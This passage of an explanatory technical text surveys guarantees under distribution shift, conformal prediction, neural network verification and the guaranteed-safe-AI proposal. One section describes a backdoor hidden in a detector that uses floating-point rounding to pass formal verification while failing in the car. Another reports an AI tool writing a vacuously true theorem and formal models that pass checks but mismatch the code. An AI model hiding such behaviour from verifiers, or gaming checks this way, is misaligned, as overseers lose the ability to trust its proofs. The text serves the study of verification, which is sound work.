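For pedestrian detection, $\lambda$ may be small. People recognise pedestrians in both sunshine and drizzle, so a classifier that does both must be possible. But a set $H$ large enough to contain that classifier will also tend to have a larger divergence.

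### Why cleverer adaptation can't remove the problem

In domain adaptation, an algorithm tries to learn a good target classifier from labelled source data and, usually, unlabelled target data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can, in general, avoid the last two terms of the bound.

Their simplest example reduces each image to a number between 0 and 1. The source contains only 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and none of these images shows a pedestrian. The target contains only 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and all of these do. No image has two different right answers, so this is a covariate shift. The numbers interleave so closely that the divergence is tiny for classifiers that use a single cut-off. But a classifier that learns "no pedestrian" from the source will be wrong on almost all of the target.

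An algorithm that studied the unlabelled target numbers would do no better. A second target could have the same numbers but no pedestrians. The algorithm would receive the same data in both cases, so it couldn't adjust its answers to fit. Every answer that is right for one target is wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them must be 50% or more, however much data the algorithm has.

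A similar construction shows that a small joint error isn't enough when the divergence is large. Both must be small, even if we assume covariate shift.

Natural images don't alternate between pedestrian and no pedestrian at every tiny step, and the paper says that adaptation clearly works in practice. But its examples show that this success depends on some relationship between source and target, and that unlabelled data may be unable to confirm that this relationship holds. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a later paper by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of that data can be unlabelled.

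One popular method of adaptation, reweighting, gives each source example a weight equal to its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. In the rare-scenes example, each rare scene gets a weight of 10 and each common one about 0.91. Applied to the old test results, these weights give the correct new error of 2.45%. (A test of 10,000 scenes contains only about 100 rare ones, though, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true error on rare scenes could be 12 points higher than the measured 20%.)

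Reweighting can also increase the target error. Suppose the source numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every image shows a pedestrian except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The classifier is limited to a single cut-off, answering "pedestrian" below it and "no pedestrian" above. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the images above 0.9. If the target consists only of images above 0.9, reweighting moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if those images still show pedestrians, but raises it from zero to 100% if they no longer do, and the unlabelled images are identical in both cases.

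### Invariance and causal structure

According to the National Academies committee, developers of a system that distinguished bears from dogs discovered that it relied on snow in the background. Snow is a useful clue in photographs where bears tend to stand in it, but a misleading one at a zoo in summer. The animal's shape is useful in both settings. Some methods therefore train on data from several environments and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them.

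A model can learn to ignore a misleading clue by relying on relationships that all its training environments share. This works if the clue varies across those environments and the shared relationships also hold in the next one. Causal knowledge can support the second assumption. For example, a bear's shape comes from its biology, which doesn't depend on where the photo is taken. The first condition fails if every bear in every training environment stands in snow, because the model then can't tell from the data whether the label refers to the bear or the snow.

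A related method trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in source and target. This reduces the divergence in the bound, but it can increase the joint error. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that the network may discard information it needs to predict the target labels, and calls the resulting error "unobservable". For example, a network could match the feature distributions of day and night by giving pedestrians at night the same features as lamp posts by day.

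### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation drops the assumption that developers know the target distribution. As Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe it, the developers choose a set $Q$ of distributions and minimise the loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

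Compare the detector from the rare-scenes example with a second one that errs on 1% of common scenes and 5% of rare ones:

| Overall error | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of scenes are rare | 0.70% | 1.04% |
| 10% are rare | 2.45% | 1.40% |
| All are rare | 20% | 5% |

Ordinary training on the original mix would select the first detector. If $Q$ contains every mix with 1% to 10% rare scenes, worst-case training selects the second, which makes a few more errors on the original mix.

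The protection extends only to distributions in $Q$. A set containing every mix of sun and rain may give no protection against snow. Making $Q$ enormous doesn't solve this, because if the set allowed any image to have any label, no classifier would do better than guessing. The developers still have to predict roughly, though not exactly, how the world might change.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee of how often it will include the truth. Suppose the brake has a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Its developers run it on 999 new images with known distances and sort the errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is 1.5 metres, the system reports each later estimate with a margin of plus or minus 1.5 metres.

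If the next image comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the first 950, so the range contains the true distance at least 95% of the time. This holds however poor the network is, since a poor network gets wider ranges. The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases, including the new one, wouldn't change their joint probability.

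The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that has memorised 90% of a population. It can achieve 90% coverage by being right about those people and wrong about everyone else. A guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets of answers.

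If we can bound the size of a shift, we can bound how much it weakens the coverage guarantee. Total variation distance measures the shift as the largest change it makes to the probability of any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most $\rho$, coverage falls by at most $\rho$. For example, if rare scenes go from 1% to 10% of all scenes and nothing else changes, $\rho$ is 0.09, so a 95% guarantee becomes 86%.

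Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extend conformal prediction to data that drift over time by giving more weight to cases that developers expect to resemble the next one, such as recent ones. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while their weighted version stayed close to it. Their theorem gives no usable coverage guarantee unless someone can bound the shift. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) acknowledges that, for its own weights, the distances in the coverage bound cannot be computed from a single stream of data. Another version of conformal prediction handles covariate shift exactly, but it requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each input, which developers usually have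 to estimate.

Zhou and colleagues avoid assumptions about the type of shift by using a small labelled sample from the target. They use part of it to train an "audit" model that predicts where the original model will fail, and the rest to set the threshold. The impossibility theorems don't apply to this method because they cover only algorithms that have no labels from the target. But labelling is slow and expensive, and the guarantee holds only until the data shift again.

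### Certifying against a model of the shift

Local robustness doesn't cover fog or snow, which change many pixels a lot. Nobody has a simple formula for how snow changes an image, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, have a second network learn it from data. This generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and a short code $z$ and produces a changed version of the image. The specification for a classifier $C$ is then

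$$\|z\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; C\big(G(x, z)\big) = y$$

The classifier must give the right answer $y$ for every version of the image that the generator can produce from a code no larger than $\delta$. A verifier can treat the generator and classifier as one network and check all permitted codes. Wu and colleagues did this for changes such as altered brightness, blur and fog on two standard sets of small images.

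The proof covers only the fog that the generator can produce, which may differ from real fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. When verification fails, an engineer can look at the image that caused the failure and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof provides no such image, so the engineer might not notice that the generator never produces thick fog.

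### When a system can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

If nobody can predict the shift, the system could try to reject unfamiliar inputs, as SMIRK's second network does. This is difficult because the detector has to recognise unfamiliar inputs after learning only from familiar ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable as its training set grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They proved several results:

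- If the algorithm must cope with every possible pair, the task isn't learnable for any non-trivial set of detectors. Some pairs overlap, so the same input can come from either distribution. The best decision then depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.
- Ruling out overlap isn't enough for typical neural networks when the number of possible inputs is infinite.
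- If the possible familiar distributions are finite in number and the inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one detector is nearly optimal against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

Although a digital camera can produce only finitely many images, the second obstacle remains in practice when there is one familiar class. Fang and colleagues show that learning in this case requires a set of detectors containing almost every possible function on those images. This is hopeless for SMIRK's camera, whose number of possible images has 869,000 digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

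Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that the task isn't always learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap, even if the algorithm can keep drawing more data. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. The task is also learnable if the two distributions have smooth probability densities and don't overlap.

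These conditions may explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where unfamiliar images tend to be very different from familiar ones. They are less reassuring for an automatic brake, because a pedestrian in an unusual costume may be close to the familiar pedestrians or far from them, depending on how the network represents images. The National Academies committee points out that networks learn only the features needed for their training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in some other feature, the network will represent it as familiar.

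### A learned guard on the operational design domain

Guarantees for a stated domain help only if the system can detect when it has left that domain, and the component that checks is often learned too. Suppose 2% of driving is in fog and a learned fog detector catches 95% of it. Then 0.1% of driving is in undetected fog. If the car moves to a coast where 20% of driving is in fog, the undetected share rises to 1%. The 95% was also measured on a particular set of foggy images, and sea fog may look different. The fog detector therefore needs the same assumption about future data as the system it protects.

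Engineers can reduce this circularity by using instruments that don't learn from data, such as a clock for daylight or a thermometer for ice. No such instrument can detect an object unlike any in the training set, and such objects can turn up even inside the domain. When the car can't identify something 100 metres ahead, the National Academies committee recommends that it slow down and move closer for a better view. That helps only if the system registers its uncertainty. If it confidently classifies the object as empty road, the car won't slow down.

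## Machine-checked proofs about particular networks and the software around them

Statistical guarantees weaken when the data shift, but a proof that covers every input in a stated set holds however often each input occurs. No known method is fast for every network, but tools can now prove useful facts about many particular networks. AI models have also begun proving facts about ordinary code.

### How a verifier bounds an output

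Take a tiny network with one input, $x$, between −1 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A developer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. This is true because the formula gives the absolute value of $x$, which is at most 1. Real networks can't be simplified this way, so a verifier works with ranges of values.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range through each operation. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and so does $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so $y$ is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. One term reaches 1 only when $x = 1$ and the other only when $x = -1$, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and ignores that both depend on the same $x$.

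Splitting the range at zero fixes this. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and $y$ is also at most 1. These two cases cover every permitted $x$, so $y$ never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

Another method, linear relaxation, keeps track of $x$. If the input $z$ to a ReLU can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the ReLU's output lies between two straight lines:

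$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The verifier can choose any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Adding them cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without splitting.

Most networks need both methods. Consider $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$, which peaks at 0.5 when $x = 0.5$. The best linear bounds (with $\alpha = \tfrac14$) only show that $w \le 0.75$. If we split the input range at zero, both ReLUs are off in the lower half, so $w = 0$ there. In the upper half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly $x$, and $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives $w \le x - (x - \tfrac12) = 0.5$.

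| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | Upper bound on $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 0.75 |
| Intervals, after splitting at zero | 1 | 1 |
| Straight lines, after splitting at zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

Branch and bound turns this into a general algorithm:

1. Bound the output over the whole set of permitted inputs. If the bound proves the property, stop.
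2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that violates the property. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. Repeat on each half.

With exact arithmetic, branch and bound must eventually finish on a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. But the number of subproblems can double with each round of splitting, so a good verifier needs bounds tight enough to let it stop early. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the contest combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

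### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, so developers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

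Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One requires that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This property is much easier to write down than a definition of a pedestrian, because the network's inputs are already distances, angles and speeds.

The standard benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Each question originally took from seconds to days to answer, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47, and for each failure the tools supplied a counterexample that engineers can examine. The proofs cover the networks' advice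 but do not establish that the aircraft stay apart.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had counted eight teams a year earlier. The main track had 467 networks and 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal from one benchmark to another:

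| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3SAT puzzles written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Distribution shifts imitated by a generator | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
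| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers, but some questions about it allow changes to only one pixel, while the transformer questions allow slight changes to every pixel. The 3SAT networks use the kind of construction used to prove that verification is NP-complete, but four tools solved all 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each.

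How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. One benchmark rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with more ReLUs that could be either on or off. This makes the network's properties harder to prove or refute without changing which ones hold.

These percentages don't predict how often the tools will succeed on a developer's own questions. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, the designers removed questions that a simple method could already prove, which makes the tools look worse. But most of the questions concern small changes around particular images. The benchmark closest to SMIRK's pedestrian detector uses a cut-down object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and tests only whether at least one box still identifies the same object. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to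 mid-2025 and also found persistent trouble with large models and little validation in real use.

The organisers give a tool 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They penalised α,β-CROWN once, nnenum 58 times and NeuralSAT 94 times. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions without a penalty. Its two-person team had Claude Code write it over two months.

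A false proof can also escape notice, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have scored full marks. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

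Most language models are far beyond what these tools can verify. One benchmark does involve text, and one of its tasks is to detect when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. The verifier checks the classifier over the smallest box of numbers that contains several paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. A counterexample may not match any real sentence, and a proof does not cover new paraphrases that fall outside the box.

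Singh (2026, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*) disputes the view that formal methods can't scale to large language models and agents. Singh's approach includes certifying specific risks, such as insecure code, and building agents that provably obey formal constraints. Such a proof could be valuable wherever somebody can state the constraint, but it wouldn't prove that the model is safe in general.

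### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a program searches for small changes that fool it. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because a verifier can miss a proof and an attack can miss a counterexample.

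Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts both certified and unsettled images, giving the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

| Network and permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | Highest possible |
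|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2 shades out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Extra width, 2 shades | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| Standard width, 8 shades | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Extra width, 8 shades | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

At two shades, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy but might be the more robust of the two. The verifier timed out too often to determine which network is more robust.

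At eight shades, few images remain unsettled, so a faster verifier would hardly help. The problem is the networks, which classify only 57% of unaltered photographs correctly. Developers who don't insist on proofs do much better. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in 2024 that a larger network kept about 74% accuracy against a standard set of attacks at eight shades. Nobody has proved anything close to that figure, and a stronger attack could lower it. A developer therefore has to choose between a network with a proof for about a third of the images and one that resists known attacks on about three-quarters of them. The second is probably better for most purposes, though its developer can't say how it will fare against an untried attack.

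### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks too large for a verifier, by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority answer can't change if the image moves by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

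The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel. $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance an image moves is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1.

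With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the movement, and the probability of the majority answer falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. This probability stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If 90% of noisy copies get the same answer and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

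The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original network, and it is statistical because developers have to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. It also takes a lot of compute. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, developers can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. That is the largest radius possible with that many copies at that confidence.

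This limit becomes severe for large images. SMIRK's camera has 360,960 pixels, and changing all of them by the same amount moves the image by that amount times $\sqrt{360{,}960}$, or about 600. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius is 0.95, so the guarantee covers a change of only 0.4 of a shade to every pixel. No digital image can change by 0.4 of a shade. (The same guarantee does cover a large change to one pixel.)

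Covering a change of two shades in every pixel would take a radius of 4.7, and therefore a $\sigma$ of at least 1.24. Such a $\sigma$ is larger than the whole difference between black and white, and the noise would probably hide a distant pedestrian. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed in 2020 that smoothing with other kinds of noise generally faces the same obstacle when every pixel can change.

### The proved network and the running network

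Verifiers usually reason about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, keeps about seven significant digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example:

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

The exact value of $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is 1, and double precision gives 1. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so the answer is 0. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting $2^{24}$ before adding 1 gives 1 in both precisions.

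A saboteur could exploit this by hiding a unit in a pedestrian detector. The unit calculates the expression, subtracts the result from 1, multiplies by 1,000 and adds that to the score for "no pedestrian". In exact arithmetic, the unit always adds zero, so a verifier can correctly prove that the detector finds a certain pedestrian. In a car that calculates in single precision, the unit adds 1,000 and the detector never finds anyone.

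Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can make a network misclassify an image inside a region that a verifier had certified. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Their attacks can also exploit the order of operations, which may vary from run to run when a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still checks a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this kind, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

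Rounding error is a smaller concern for developers who trust whoever trained the network. If they can bound the error on the actual hardware, they can use the verifier to prove the property with a margin larger than that error. Fixed-point arithmetic makes the error easier to bound because it spaces numbers evenly.

Rounding also complicates the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is allowed, the tool still gets points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

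### Proofs that start from an explanation

Branch and bound doesn't use any understanding of how a network works, and someone who had that understanding might find a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's parameters carry out.

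"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. For a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, trying every input means running the network about 16.8 million times. But if we know that the network first gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output, we could check these two steps separately. Checking that larger numbers always get more weight than smaller ones involves only $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ pairs.

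Gross, Agrawal and colleagues built 102 proof strategies along these lines, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful explanation gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle was noise, because a trained network carries out its algorithm only approximately and the small errors follow no pattern that a proof can exploit. The proof must assume the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up over the calculation.

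A large language model would need a far longer explanation, and nobody has one. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team's more tractable tools translate a model's internal activity into text, which can help people monitor the model but doesn't supply the exact statements that a proof needs.

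### AI-written proofs about ordinary code

Ordinary code doesn't have this problem, because its structure is explicit, but proofs about it have mostly been too much work to write. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proof of correctness is eight times as long as the compiler. In the essay *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this. It doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

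Much of this has already happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal, who co-wrote the compact-proofs paper, took part. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

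The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs and looks for crashes. Claude's proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash at 239 of the points where these tests enter the libraries. Testing could never cover all of those inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property proved, which is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).

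According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

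The no-crash guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- **The processor and operating system:** the proofs use mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and real ones must behave as the models do.
- **The compiled file:** someone who compiles the same library for a laptop with an x86 processor runs different machine code, which these proofs don't cover.
- **The entry points:** other ways of calling the library may still crash it.
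- **The proof checker:** it must not accept an invalid proof.

A proof about compiled code does not have to assume that the compiler has no bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this approach but points out that people still have to trust large models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants engineers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

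### Why specification is now the harder part

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI tool had to translate into formal language the deliberately false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The correct value is $5 \times 9 = 45$.) The tool wrote a theorem in which $x$ had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the theorem is true only because its assumption never holds, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

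The mathematical model of a program can also be wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the part of the etcd database that keeps its copies in agreement. The result passed every check, but it was essentially a textbook description of the general method and had little to do with etcd's code. In tests of several leading AI systems, the formal models they wrote scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that this work needs experts, but the examples support that claim.

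Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same experience from the user's side. Claude could write the proofs with little supervision, but the definitions and statements that people had to check and trust took more effort. The exercise was still worthwhile because it exposed an error in 30 pages of the company's mathematics.

The 123 libraries largely avoided this difficulty, because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and existing tests already showed where to look. This is probably a large part of why the method scaled so well. Most requirements lack these advantages. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's unwritten rules and rarely trigger the signals that automated tools rely on. For example, a program that checks passwords might accept an empty one without crashing,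 and a proof that it never crashes would still be valid.

In an emergency braking system like SMIRK, AI could now plausibly prove that the image-loading software never crashes and that the radar code raises an alert whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. Both properties are easy to specify. However, both proofs could be correct even if the detector misses one in six pedestrians at the edge of the frame.

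## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

A proof that a program never crashes covers the program's behaviour but not its effects on people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending proof to those effects. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may fail to find the dangerous behaviour. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

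A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- **World model:** a mathematical description that predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action.
- **Safety specification:** a statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

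For an emergency brake, the world model would describe how cars slow down and how pedestrians move, the specification could be a minimum distance from pedestrians, and the verifier would check each driving command before the car carried it out. This avoids the main obstacle to verifying large networks, because nobody has to understand the AI that chose the command, but it requires building a model of the world.

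### How strict each part has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
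| Specification (0 to 7) | Plain language that an AI system interprets (2) | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts (4) | Everything that people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | A standard set of tests (2) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

Under the proposal, a guarantee is strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, where the search also calculates how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives a limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the world model. Designers can mix levels, for instance by modelling a car's sensors strictly and its passengers loosely. But a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator could be correct for the simulator and still not hold in the real world.

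### A DNA synthesiser in two versions

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA from a sequence of letters. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagine terrorists who design a virus with AI and pay a laboratory to make its DNA. They propose synthesisers that won't run without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, list a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier projects. They also describe a much more ambitious system that judges whether any given sequence is too risky to make.

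| Part | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine makes nothing whose risk of harmful use exceeds a set limit |
| World model | How the machine turns an order into DNA | How molecular structures cause disease |
| Verifier | A check of each order against the list, and a proof that no command can bypass the check | A proof, for each sequence, that the risk is below the limit |

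In the narrow version, a biosafety board uses some knowledge of biology to draw up the list. Engineers then model the machine's software, its processor, the valves that release the chemicals, and the kinds of tampering an attacker might try. They prove once, without using any biology, that the valves in this model never open before the check has finished. After that, a small piece of code compares each order with the list.

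The guarantee doesn't cover a customer who orders two approved fragments and joins them in a laboratory. Banning known pathogens instead of approving known safe sequences would leave a larger gap. DNA can encode each building block of a protein in about three ways on average, so a protein of 300 blocks has roughly $3^{300}$, or $10^{143}$, encodings. The checker would have to translate each order into a protein before comparing it with the list, and someone would have to decide how different a protein must be from those on the list to count as harmless.

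### No complete rules for biology or society

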